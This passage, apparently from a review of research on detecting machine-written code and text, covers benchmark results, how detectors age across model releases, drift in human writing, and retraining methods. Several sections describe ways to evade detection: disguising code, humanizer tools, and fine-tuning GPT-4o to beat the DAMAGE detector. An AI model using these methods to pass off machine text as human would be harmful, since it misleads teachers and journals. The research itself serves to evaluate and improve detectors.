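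Those functions had fooled the old detector but not the new one, and a fresh search against the new detector might find other weaknesses. The machine-written functions all came from one version of ChatGPT from April 2023. Yin and colleagues recommend re-testing the detector periodically on code from newer models. They also note that people may make larger changes than the program does, such as splitting a function in two.

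### Code from unfamiliar settings

Code detectors can fail badly even when nobody has disguised the code. AICD Bench, by Orel and colleagues, extends the *Droid* data to 2 million programs, nine languages and 77 models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In its human-or-machine test, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar languages and purposes, every trained detector scored below the random baseline's macro-F1 of 0.457. The best, a simple classifier based on word patterns, scored 0.431, and the neural networks scored between 0.255 and 0.341.

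A score below guessing suggests that the detectors were systematically wrong. All six classifiers that used syntax-tree features scored exactly 0.180, which is what a detector would score by always giving the rarer label. If a share $p$ of the programs belongs to one class, a detector that always gives that label has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for that class and 0 for the other, so its macro-F1 is $p/(1+p)$. Orel and colleagues report that always giving the more common label would score 0.438, so that class must make up about 0.78 of the programs. The rarer class makes up the other 0.22, and always giving its label would score $0.22/1.22$, or 0.180.

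The six classifiers evidently gave every program the rarer label. That label must have been "machine", so they misclassified every human-written program in the test. If they had labelled everything human, Orel and colleagues could not have found human-written programs that all the detectors misclassified.

A detector in this state may still be useful, because its scores can rank machine code above human code even if nearly all of them lie above the threshold. Skurla and colleagues found clear evidence of this in SemEval-2026 Task 13, a competition with a similar test. Their best model scored 0.48 when it flagged every program it gave at least a 50% probability of being machine-written, and 0.70 when it flagged only those it gave a probability of 100%. Thenmozhi D., Adithya S and colleagues (2026) raised another entry's score from 0.47 to 0.56 by recalibrating it, again without further training.

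Changing a detector's threshold takes far less work than retraining it, but choosing the new threshold requires either code from the new setting that is known to be human-written or a good estimate of how much of the code there is machine-written. A university that moved a detector from first-year exercises to final projects could get human-written code from final projects that predate coding assistants.

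### Why purpose matters more than language

In AICD Bench, detectors did much worse on code written for an unfamiliar purpose than on code in an unfamiliar language. Their average macro-F1 fell to 0.20 when only the purpose was unfamiliar, and was 0.21 when both were. Both scores are close to the 0.18 that a detector would get by labelling everything machine-written.

*Droid* found a similar pattern when the researchers trained detectors on one language or one purpose at a time. A detector trained only on Java had an F1 of 0.96 on both C# and C/C++, and 0.95 on Go. It did worse on JavaScript (0.80) and Python (0.76), whose syntax is less like Java's. A detector trained only on contest solutions scored 0.98 on other contest solutions, but 0.61 on research code and 0.50 on general software.

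The likely reason is that a programmer's habits depend more on what the code is for than on the language. People who solve contest problems are in a hurry and will never maintain the result, so they use short names and few comments in any language. Ispas and Nisioi found that in the competition's training data, which consisted of contest solutions, the median human program had 319 characters and the median machine-written program had 726. A detector can do well on such data by treating long, carefully explained code as machine-written.

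This rule still works on contest solutions in a new language, because they are still short and hasty. But it also flags human code from maintained projects, which is long and documented because colleagues have to understand it. A new language mostly changes the keywords and punctuation of human and machine code alike, whereas a new purpose can change how people write code while machine code stays much the same.

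Length can't be the whole explanation, since Ispas and Nisioi also found that human programs in C++ and Java were longer than machine ones on average. Orel and colleagues examined which parts of a program most influenced the neural detectors. They found that the detectors gave too much weight to contest templates, such as `class Solution`, and that explanatory words often made the detectors wrongly label other kinds of code as machine-written.

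General-purpose language models don't learn these shortcuts from the benchmark's training data. Orel and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step about who had written each program in a 5% sample. It scored 0.62 on the human-or-machine test, which is better than any trained detector but still far too low for practical use. On a harder task with four labels, it scored only 0.28, while the best trained detector scored 0.62.

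### Results from the 2026 competition

SemEval-2026 Task 13 shows how much deliberate preparation for unfamiliar code can achieve. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports that the main task provided 500,000 training programs, about 457,000 of them in Python. The test added five languages, research code and production code.

The organisers' baseline, a standard neural classifier, scored 0.305, below the 0.50 expected from guessing. Ispas and Nisioi's detector came sixth of 81 with 0.737, and Skurla and colleagues' came tenth with 0.698. Preparing for unfamiliar code therefore made a large difference, but even these detectors made far more mistakes than the near-perfect results on familiar code would suggest.

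Ispas and Nisioi prepared for new languages by repeatedly training on two of the three languages and testing on the third. They chose their threshold using those results and a set of programs that a simple classifier had got wrong. On a labelled part of the test data, their best detector misclassified 14% of C++ and Java programs, 19% of C programs and 20% of JavaScript programs. Another of their detectors misclassified 38% of the JavaScript programs.

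Chauhan and Nur used a method that should also help against renamed variables. They trained their detector on each program both in its original form and with every name, number and piece of quoted text replaced by a generic placeholder. The training penalized differences between the detector's predictions for the two versions, which discouraged it from relying on particular names. Removing the penalty lowered macro-F1 on familiar code by only 0.5 percentage points. The researchers expected a larger effect on unfamiliar code but didn't measure it.

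Chauhan and Nur report a macro-F1 of 0.993 on familiar code and 0.845 on the test data. The second figure is higher than the official scores of the teams above, but it probably isn't comparable, because it may refer to a smaller labelled sample. They also give error rates for each class, which require the correct labels, and Skurla and colleagues say the organisers hadn't released the labels for the official test.

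On whatever data the team used, the detector caught 94% of machine code and wrongly flagged 24% of human code. Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, so a team can improve its score by accepting many false positives in return for more detections. A ranking at a 1% false-positive rate might be quite different. The mistakes were hard to predict from any simple rule. The detector flagged an unusually short human function with no comments, and it passed a GPT-4 function with many tutorial-like comments.

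### Telling disguised code from joint work

AICD Bench also has a task in which detectors label code as human, machine, hybrid (human code that a model completed or rewrote) or disguised. Orel and colleagues report that the best detector, a neural network called ModernBERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.62. The table shows how it labelled each kind of program.

| Actual source | Human | Machine | Hybrid | Disguised |
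|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.7% | 7.4% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Machine | 2.8% | 78.1% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Hybrid | 2.2% | 58.1% | 39.1% | 0.6% |
| Disguised | 7.3% | 18.6% | 1.9% | 72.2% |

The detector labeled 72.2% of disguised code as disguised, 18.6% as machine-written and only 7.3% as human. For a teacher, the first figure understates how well the detector did, because the "machine" label is also correct about authorship.

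The false positives are more worrying. The detector gave 23.3% of human programs some other label, most often "hybrid". A teacher who acted only on "machine" and "disguised" would catch 90.8% of the disguised programs but would still wrongly flag 8.7% of the human ones. The test was also harder on human code than on disguised code. Half of it consisted of human and hybrid programs from collections missing from the training data, while all the disguised programs came from familiar sources. The detection rate for unfamiliar disguises could be much lower.

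The detector did worst on hybrid code, labelling most of it machine-written. That label is defensible for the many programs that were human code completely rewritten by a Llama model. But a programmer who has a model tidy up finished work risks the same label as one who has the model write everything. Skurla and colleagues had similar trouble in the competition's version of this task, where they came fifth of 32 with a macro-F1 of 0.686. On a separate test set, their detector most often confused machine and hybrid code.

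### Newer models and coding agents

No published study appears to follow a code detector across successive model releases, so it is unknown how quickly code detectors lose accuracy. Published studies also don't appear to test detectors on code from the coding agents of 2026, which can edit many files and run tests on their own. The newest generators in AICD Bench are 2025 models, such as Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

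The closest evidence comes from a different task in AICD Bench, in which detectors had to name the family of models that produced a program. Their macro-F1 averaged 0.149 for models in the training data and 0.046 for other models from the same families, which suggests that related models can write code quite differently. But both scores are very low, and a detector that can't identify the family may still recognise that a machine wrote the program.

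*Droid* tested DroidDetect on 15,000 Python programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten from a new collection, and the detector caught 99% of them. Llama 3.3 was also one of the 43 models used to create the detector's training data, so the test shows that it can handle new programs, but not whether it can handle new models. On human code that was new to the detector, the smaller version wrongly flagged 6% and the larger one 4%.

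Agents could make detection harder, because an agent that works in an existing project can imitate its names and commenting style without being asked. They could also make it easier, because they may write much more code at a time, which would give a detector more evidence. Current tests can't show which effect is stronger, because they use single pieces of code, of at most 300 lines in *Droid* and AICD Bench. Chauhan and Nur acknowledge that they don't know how their detector would perform on projects with several files.

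New training data will also be harder to label. *Droid* didn't exclude human code written after coding assistants became popular, so some of its "human" programs may be partly machine-written. It tried to correct for this by removing the 7% of human programs that an earlier detector was least certain about. With four labels, this raised the larger detector's F1 from 0.931 to 0.943. The filter may also have removed genuine human code in unusual styles, which a detector must be trained on to avoid flagging people who write that way.

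## How detectors age as models and human writing change

Researchers have tracked text detectors, but not code detectors, across several years of model releases. Human writing changes more slowly than models do, and other researchers have measured how this change makes detectors more likely to flag honest writers.

### Three years of model releases

Nakajima and Mizuno provide the most thorough evidence. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Fourteen of the versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, with release dates from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model first reduced an abstract to a list of points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The researchers converted dashes, quotation marks and similar characters to one plain form in every text, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by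 recognising typography.

They then trained detectors under four maintenance scenarios, which imitate institutions that update their detectors, some more promptly than others. Every detector used the same type of neural network and was trained on 3,164 human abstracts and one AI rewrite of each, so the scenarios differ only in which models produced the rewrites. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 5,000 other human abstracts.

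| Scenario | Rewrites in the training data | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version under test | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | The version under test and all earlier ones from the same company | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | All earlier versions from the same company | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Frozen | The company's earliest version in the study | At most 0.6% for a GPT-4 detector from GPT-5 onward; 86% for a Qwen2.5 detector on Qwen3.8 |

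In practice, detectors can usually be trained only on past versions, because a new model's text reaches a journal before anyone has collected examples of it. Each company's earliest version has no predecessor, which leaves 20 versions to test. For 18 of them, the median detection rate was 95.4%, and the lowest was 85.5%, for GPT-5.1. Detection rates stayed high even after some large technical changes. Llama 4 was Meta's first model in the study with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, and the detector trained on its predecessors caught 99.2% of its rewrites. The detection rate was only 3.8% for Meta's next version in the study, Muse-Glimmer, which was the first openly available model in the Muse family.

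Frozen detectors aged very differently depending on which company's models they were trained to detect. The one trained only on GPT-4 missed almost everything from GPT-5 onward. The one trained only on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by a Qwen model almost two years newer. Detection didn't fall steadily with each newer model, so a frozen detector can do better on a later model than on an earlier one.

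The two collapses don't depend on the type of detector. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the experiment with a much simpler program that considers only which words occur in each sentence. Its median detection rate was 92.9% when trained on the current version. When trained only on past versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The collapses also appeared with two other rewriting instructions, one of which only asked the model to improve the text's clarity and coherence. That instruction made detection harder even for detectors trained on the current version. With about 400 papers to train on, their median detection rate was 75.9%, compared with 97.3% for the original two-step method.

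Even at a more lenient threshold, with 5% false positives, the detectors trained on past versions caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for human and machine text, the Muse-Glimmer results at every threshold imply that its rewrites scored only about 0.56 standard deviations above human abstracts on average. Under the same assumption, Llama 4's rewrites had scored about 4.7 standard deviations above them.

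### Vocabulary as a warning signal

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained one detector on each version and tested it on all the others. Success depended more on the models' generation than on which company made them. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, another company's model from about the same time. One trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company.

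To explain this pattern, they measured how much the vocabularies of two versions differ. For each version they counted how often every word occurs in its rewrites, which gives a probability distribution over words. They then compared pairs of distributions, $P$ and $Q$, by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

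Here $M$ is the average of the two distributions. The divergence measures how much information a single word gives, on average, about which of the two models wrote it. It is 0 if the models' word frequencies are identical and 1 if they have no words in common, in which case any word is enough to identify the model. For example, if a language has only the words "show" and "reveal", and one model uses them equally often while another uses "reveal" 90% of the time, their divergence is about 0.15.

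The more two versions' vocabularies differed, the worse detectors trained on one did on the other. The rank correlation between vocabulary divergence and detection rate was −0.85 across all 253 pairs, −0.92 for versions from the same company and −0.74 for versions from different companies. Models released further apart tend to differ more, but time explains little of the correlation, which was still −0.79 after adjusting for the gap between release dates. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions on which detection collapsed, were the two whose vocabulary was furthest from that of any earlier version by the same company. If vocabulary were unrelated to the collapses, the chance of picking exactly those two out of 20 would be one in 190.

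Ren and colleagues found a similar relationship with a different measure. They converted sentences from five models into lists of numbers and trained a simple classifier to tell each pair of models apart. More mistakes meant that the two models were more alike, and detectors trained on one model of such a pair also tended to work better on the other (a correlation of 0.755). In one pairing, a detector trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The analysis covers only ten pairs, and the researchers call it suggestive.

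The simpler program shows that new vocabulary is enough to defeat a detector that uses only words, but there is no proof that it causes the neural detectors to fail. Those detectors process whole passages and may depend on word choice, sentence structure or the order of arguments. All of these probably change together, because companies change many things at once when they train a new generation of models. To test whether new vocabulary alone defeats the neural detectors, researchers would have to change a model's vocabulary while keeping the rest of its style fixed.

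Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the divergence as an early warning that a detector needs checking. It requires a sample of the new model's rewrites and no human text. But anyone with such a sample could run the detector on it and measure the detection rate directly. The divergence would be more useful to someone who maintains many detectors, or who wants to know which earlier models a new one resembles.

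### How Pangram did on the same 23 versions

Pangram, a commercial detector, has far more training data than these experimental ones, and its maker keeps updating it. Nakajima and Mizuno sent it 400 rewrites by each of the 23 model versions and counted a miss only when it labelled a rewrite "fully human-written". It missed about 32% overall, ranging from 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, and a detector that strict will miss more machine text than one that accepts 1% false positives. But strictness can't explain why it missed about twelve times as many rewrites by Muse-Glimmer as by GPT-5.

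Its misses weren't significantly related to the models' release dates. The rank correlation was 0.25, but with only 23 model versions the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, which doesn't rule out a moderate tendency to miss newer models. The test is also a poor measure of ageing, because 18 of the 23 models had appeared by the time Pangram released the tested version, 3.3.2, in May 2026, and the company could have trained it on those 18. Muse-Glimmer appeared three months after that release, which fits the idea that unfamiliarity made it hard to detect.

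Pangram's accuracy also varied by field of research, as it missed 45.2% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% of those in the social sciences. A journal that relied on it would therefore catch undisclosed AI use more often in some disciplines than in others. These figures are for version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired on 30 September 2026.

### The release of GPT-5.4

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Shortly afterwards, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 abstracts from 2010 on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and tested the rewrites on version 3.2 of the detector Pangram. Pangram labelled only 34% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted. It was almost perfect on older models' rewrites of the same abstracts and made no mistakes on the human originals. When the researchers repeated the test after Pangram's May update, the detector did much better on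 GPT-5.4.

In Pangram's own test, by contrast, the detector flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT-5.4 samples (99.5%) as fully AI-generated, although it had not been trained on that model. Masrour (2026) reported the result in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* the day after the model's release.

Chance can't explain the gap, because even with only 100 abstracts the true rate is unlikely to be above 44%. The difference in counting can't explain it either, because Ren and colleagues got the lower figure even though they counted "AI-assisted" as a detection and the company did not. They mention text length as a possible reason, and say their instructions and abstracts may have been unlike anything in Pangram's training data.

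The second suggestion seems more likely. According to Masrour, the company generated its samples with its own synthetic data pipeline, across a variety of uses and prompts. If the same pipeline also supplies Pangram's training examples, the company's test combined a new model with familiar kinds of request. The independent test combined a new model with an unusual task. Pangram caught older models' rewrites of the same abstracts and the new model's other writing, so it failed only when the new model was given the unusual task. Both results can then be correct, but the company's figure is weak evidence of how well Pangram works on scientific abstracts, which journals and conferences use it to check.

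The releases that cause trouble also differ between detectors. Experimental detectors trained only on GPT-5's predecessors failed to detect its text, but *Do AI Detectors Work Against GPT-5?* (Emi, 2025), published the day GPT-5 was released, claimed that Pangram detected it reliably without having trained on it. When GPT-5.4 was tested, the experimental detectors, by then trained on GPT-5 and its first successors, caught at least 85% of its rewrites, while Pangram missed most of them. The tests used different texts and the claim about GPT-5 comes from a vendor, but it would be unwise to assume that other detectors can handle a new release because one does.

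### Whether newer models are harder to detect in themselves

A detector might catch less of a new model's text because the model writes more like people, or just because the detector wasn't trained on text in that style. Training it on examples of the new model's text would fully solve only the second problem.

The experiments on PNAS abstracts suggest that detectors miss a model's text mostly because they haven't trained on it. Detectors trained on GPT-5 caught essentially all of its rewrites, and those trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. Muse-Glimmer may be somewhat harder to detect than most models, since its own detector caught only 84.6% when trained on an eighth of the data, against a median of 97.3% across all versions. But that difference is far too small to explain a fall to 3.8%.

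Detectors trained on newer models can also miss older ones, which is even better evidence that versions differ from each other without the newer one being much closer to human writing. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If newer models were simply closer to human writing, these detectors should have caught the older model easily. In the study's 104 pairs of versions from the same company, a detector trained only on the older version missed most of the newer one's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the reverse happened in 41. A journal therefore still has to account for old models, since people keep using them and text written with them stays in circulation.

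Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *EvoBench*. They tested 14 detectors on 29 model versions from seven families, using news, stories, medical answers, social media posts and academic reviews. They report that more advanced models in a family are harder to detect, and that no detector performed consistently across all the versions. In the GPT-4o family, 13 of the 14 detectors had a lower average AUROC on the other versions than on the original. Among companies' own updates, the Claude Haiku update lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC the most, from 0.91 on the March 2024 version to 0.65 on the October 2024 version.

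But their comparisons mix a model's age with its size. One of their main examples of a more advanced model is Claude 3 Opus, which is a week older than the Haiku version they compare it with, so age can't explain its slightly lower AUROC. Comparisons between models of the same size show almost no change. For Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter models, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.83 over three generations. For Meta's 70-billion-parameter models, it fell from 0.89 to 0.88 between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, while RADAR's rose from 0.80 to 0.81.

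Even the real drops were uneven across detectors and kinds of text. Between the first and last versions of GPT-4o, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.70 on news articles, but by no more than 0.06 on any other kind of text. RADAR's AUROC fell by only 0.02 with the new Claude Haiku, whose text Fast-DetectGPT detected poorly. If the models' writing had generally become more like human writing, both detectors should have done worse on most kinds of text.

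According to Yu and colleagues, a detector such as Fast-DetectGPT can lose accuracy when an update makes the generator less like the model that the detector uses for scoring. They also suspect that designers have fitted their detectors too closely to the model versions in popular benchmarks, but this can't fully explain why Fast-DetectGPT, which dates from 2023, lost accuracy on later versions of a model that didn't exist until May 2024.

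Anyone can modify an openly available model, and a detector's maker may not know that the new version exists. The benchmark includes Llama 2 models that developers outside Meta had fine-tuned or pruned (made smaller by removing parts of the network). Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.95 on Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and 0.61 on one of the pruned models, a larger drop than any company's update caused. RADAR did slightly better on the pruned model than on Meta's version.

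Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) found more encouraging results in *LLMTrace*. They collected English and Russian texts by people and 38 models, then tested a detector on model families left out of its training. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 93.2% of the text by a Llama model when trained without the Llama family, compared with 93.4% after full training. Leaving out the model's family lowered the rate from 85.9% to 84.6% for a Mistral model and raised it slightly for a DeepSeek model.

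This result can be reconciled with the collapses at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer because the experiment left out only one model family. The training data still contained many other models from the same period, and in the tests on PNAS abstracts, detectors carried over well between rival models of similar age. Removing every model released after a certain date would have been a harder test and closer to real use.

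Tolstykh and colleagues also tested whether a generator's release date affects detection. They trained two detectors to find machine-written passages inside partly human texts. One scored higher on newer generators, by 0.11 per release year on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other showed no significant trend. They warn against concluding that newer models are easier to detect, because the oldest generators were also small open models with few examples in the training data. Their collection doesn't allow a clean test, which would compare models of the same size and openness from different years. The results give no sign that newer models are inherently harder to detect, but they don't rule out a small effect in either direction.

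### Changes in human writing

The human writing in a detector's training data also becomes outdated. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how much this matters, but they couldn't be sure that people had written recent text. So they imagined that language models had come into wide use just after 2010, and that developers could therefore trust only text from that year or earlier to be human. They trained a detector on abstracts from 2010 and machine-written counterparts, then tested it on abstracts from every second year up to 2020, all of which were certainly written by people.

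The detector's false-positive rate rose from 14.1% on human sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020. Both rates are high because the detector judged single sentences at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and they are far too high to justify accusing anyone. For a stricter detector, the increase would be smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion. If human scores were normally distributed and shifted by the amount these figures imply, a threshold that flagged 1% of human sentences in 2010 would flag about 3% by 2020. The scores of machine-written sentences hardly changed over the decade.

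Part of the shift may come from a changing mix of papers, since computer science made up a growing share of arXiv during those years. A detector's users would get the same wrong flags whatever the cause.

The drift also distorts estimates of how much text machines have written. Ren and colleagues took a method that many studies use to estimate the machine-written share of a collection and trained it on text from 2010. It put the share at 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020, although the true figure was practically zero. They also trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. These detectors found an increase in AI use more than three times as large as that found by a method that adjusts to the unlabelled text it receives. Nobody knows the true figure for those years. Pangram's estimate was close to the lower one, which suggests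 that its large and varied training set has protected it from this problem so far.

Hardly anyone can prove that recent writing is human, which makes it hard to keep a detector up to date by training it on recent human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 5 million web pages and estimated that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. A developer who collected web pages today and labelled them all "human" would give roughly a quarter of them a wrong or doubtful label. Choosing prominent sites would help only partly, because the estimate for the best-connected sites was still 11.6%.

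Using a detector to remove machine-written pages doesn't solve the problem. Like the filter that *Droid* applied to human code, it could discard human work in unusual styles, and it would keep any machine text it misses. Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with prominent detection companies and learned of no solution except paying people to write. This is expensive, the company has to make sure that the writers don't use a model, and people who write for pay may not write like students or scientists. New machine text, by contrast, costs little to produce, and the company knows for certain that a machine wrote it.

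The shortage also makes it hard to know how often detectors wrongly flag human writing today. Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 abstracts, but they came from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and the NeurIPS organisers' control papers came from 2022. Such tests show that a detector recognises human writing from those years, but not how often it would wrongly flag the writing of someone who learned scientific English after 2022, perhaps partly by reading model-generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimated their detectors' false-positive rates on pages from before 2022, so their statistical model had to allow for the possibility that these rates had changed since.

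### Gradual or sudden decline

Current evidence suggests that detectors lose their ability to catch machine text mostly in sudden drops, when new models are released. A typical release lowers a well-maintained detector's detection rate by a few percentage points until its next update, and an occasional release lowers it to nearly zero. Detectors seem to wrongly flag human writing more often as time passes, with the rate rising gradually by a little over one percentage point a year in the simulation that used single sentences.

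GPT-5 is the best evidence for a jump, because OpenAI released it only four months after GPT-4.1, the previous version in the study, which left little time for gradual change. Muse-Glimmer is a less clear case. It came 16 months after Llama 4, with no Meta model between them in the study, so a steady change over that period would also look like a jump. Pangram's detection of GPT-5.4 abstracts collapsed abruptly, but that result comes from 100 abstracts of one kind.

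There are therefore few clear jumps, and all of them concern scientific abstracts. Nobody has run a comparable test on student essays or fiction, or on Anthropic's models, which Nakajima and Mizuno left out because of the company's terms. Even so, a detector's age is a poor guide to how much machine text it misses. A two-year-old detector may still work if the models people use have changed little, and one updated last month may fail on a model released since then.

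When a detector starts to miss text from a new model, its users could easily overlook the failure. A university would see fewer flags, but it would also see fewer if students had stopped using AI. To find out whether the detector is failing, someone has to generate text with the new model on the kind of assignment the university sets and measure how much of it the detector catches.

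## What retraining restores and what it costs

The first step in updating a detector is to measure how much of a new model's text it catches. The later steps can restore nearly all the lost detection, as they did for GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. Training can take little compute, and Ren and colleagues needed only about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor for each of their detectors. Most of the effort goes into finding suitable examples, keeping false positives down and ensuring that the new version still recognises text from older models.

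### The steps of an update

Suppose a journal has a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts, and a company releases a new model. The detector's maintainer first has the model rewrite about 100 abstracts and runs the detector on them. This small sample would be enough to reveal a large drop in the detection rate. If the rate were still 95%, the chance of catching 85 or fewer out of 100 would be below one in a thousand.

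When a detector fails, the maintainer collects training examples. Text that the maintainer generates needs no labelling. Texts that users submit would be more realistic, but Ren and colleagues point out that a company such as Pangram doesn't know who wrote them, so it can't use them for ordinary training. For disguised text, the maintainer has to find out which humanizers people use and run text through them. Even a few examples can help. In *On the Generalization and Adaptation Ability of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) added a few labelled texts by Llama 3.1 to the training data of detectors built for other models. This improved the detectors' performance at telling Llama 3.1's text from human text by 13.2% on average.

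The maintainer then retrains the detector on a mixture of new machine text, old machine text and human text. Leaving one of these out can reduce accuracy. In the MASH study, classifiers retrained without undisguised text became less accurate on it.

Retraining changes the detector's scores, so the old threshold may now flag a different share of human writing. To reset it, the maintainer scores human texts that the detector hasn't trained on and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. This takes thousands of texts. With 5,000, 50 score above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate is probably within 0.3 percentage points of the 1% target. With only 100, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of human writing has about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of them.

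Before release, the maintainer tests the updated detector on text from the new model, text from older models still in use, and several kinds of human writing. An update can change the verdict on an unaltered text, so an institution that acts on a flag should record which version of the detector produced it.

### Hard-negative mining

Adding more examples at random soon stops helping. When Emi and Spero trained early versions of Pangram on larger and larger random samples, performance levelled off at about 400,000 examples, and accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million. They suggest that most examples were too easy. A network that already gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.999 receives a penalty of only 0.001, so the example barely changes it.

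Their remedy was hard-negative mining, which means finding texts that the detector gets wrong and adding them to its training set. They trained a detector on 360,000 examples, then ran it on the rest of their human texts, about 24 million in all. In each round, they picked up to 10,000 wrongly flagged texts from each kind of writing, or about 80,000 in total, and had a language model write a mirror of each one. They added both the human texts and the mirrors to the training set, retrained the detector, and repeated the process until a new version was no better than the last. Without the mirrors, the detector could learn to label as human anything that resembled the added texts, including machine-written imitations of them.

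Emi and Spero set aside about 4 million human texts that they never used in the mining. The detector's false-positive rate on these fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and on Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. The detector can't have memorised these texts, so it must have learned something more general about human writing. For email, which Emi and Spero had kept out of training entirely, the rate fell from 6.60% to zero in one table, but elsewhere they report 0.8% for a large collection of emails.

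These are a vendor's own figures for human text alone, and a detector could achieve them just by flagging less. The finished detector did reach 99% accuracy on the company's benchmark of 1,976 documents, which rules out the possibility that it simply stopped flagging text. The mining looks only for human texts that the detector flagged, not for machine texts that it missed. Developers can mine for those too. Yin and colleagues did roughly that for code when they retrained a detector on altered programs that had fooled it.

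Mining also needs a lot of human text, and student essays, where false accusations matter most, are scarce. Emi and Spero had only 23,000, too few to mine. Even so, they report in a table that the false-positive rate on student writing fell from 0.75% to 0.04%, though they describe it in the text as unchanged. If they held out the same share of essays as of other texts, they tested about 3,300 essays, and 0.04% of those is about one essay.

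### Training on humanized text

The best-documented attempt to retrain a text detector against humanizers is DAMAGE, by Masrour and colleagues at Pangram Labs, which sells detectors. They first audited 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools, reading samples of the output and sorting the tools into three tiers. The eight tools in the top tier largely preserved the tone and vocabulary of the original. The middle tier made the writing worse but kept its message, and the bottom tier added nonsense such as invented citations and rows of question marks. When GPT-4o compared the humanized text with the original, it chose the humanized version as more fluent 26% of the time for the top tier, 15% for the middle and 3% for the bottom. The tiers describe only quality, so a tool in the bottom tier might still evade detectors well.

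The team then trained two detectors that differed mainly in whether the training data included humanized text. For DAMAGE, such text made up only about 0.68% of the data, because each tool's basic subscription limits how much it rewrites per month. To compensate, the team used each humanized text 18 times as often as the other texts. If the 0.68% is the share before this repetition, humanized text made up about 11% of what the network processed.

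They ran both human and machine texts through the humanizers and kept the label "human" for the human ones. A humanizer's traces therefore didn't indicate machine authorship, so the network had to learn from evidence of who wrote the original. Leaving out the humanized human texts lowered the detection rate on humanized machine text from 97.5% to 95.6%.

The table shows the results on student essays. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold.

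| Detector | Humanized text caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Humanized text caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 29.7% | 5.4% | 28.2% |
| GPTZero | 34.5% | 1.5% | 60.0% |
| Without humanized training text | 73.1% | 0.3% | 95.7% |
| DAMAGE | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |

At the default thresholds, training on humanized text seems to add 24 percentage points of detection. But DAMAGE also wrongly flagged human essays about 12 times as often as the detector trained without humanized text. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for human and machine text, that simpler detector would have caught about 94% of the humanized text at a threshold that flagged 3.4% of human essays. About 21 of the 24 points therefore came from flagging more text, both human and machine, which the simpler detector could have done without retraining. The remaining gain is still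 worthwhile. At a 5% false positive rate, DAMAGE missed 1.7% of humanized text and the simpler detector missed 4.3%. At a 1% rate, under the same assumption, they would miss about 7% and 15%.

The team trained DAMAGE only on the output of top-tier humanizers because including all the tools raised the false-positive rate to 6.0% at the default threshold. But with the threshold set for 5% false positives, the version trained on all the tools caught 98.9% of humanized text, at least as much as DAMAGE did. Changing the threshold might therefore have reduced false positives enough without excluding any tools from training.

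Masrour and colleagues write that DAMAGE can handle humanizers it has never encountered, but they don't report separate results for the humanizers it trained on and the others. The detector trained on no humanized text provides better evidence, because every humanizer was new to it and it still caught 95.7% of their output at 5% false positives. Training on a wide range of ordinary machine text apparently gives considerable protection against humanizers, at least those available when the team ran its tests. It doesn't protect against all of them, since Karr and colleagues later found a humanizer that defeated Pangram almost completely.

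The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o to beat DAMAGE. They collected humanized texts that the detector had failed to flag, paired each with the machine text it came from, and trained the model to turn the machine text into the humanized version. DAMAGE caught 93.2% of the resulting texts at its default threshold. GPT-4o preferred them to the originals in only 14% of comparisons, about the same as for a middle-tier humanizer.

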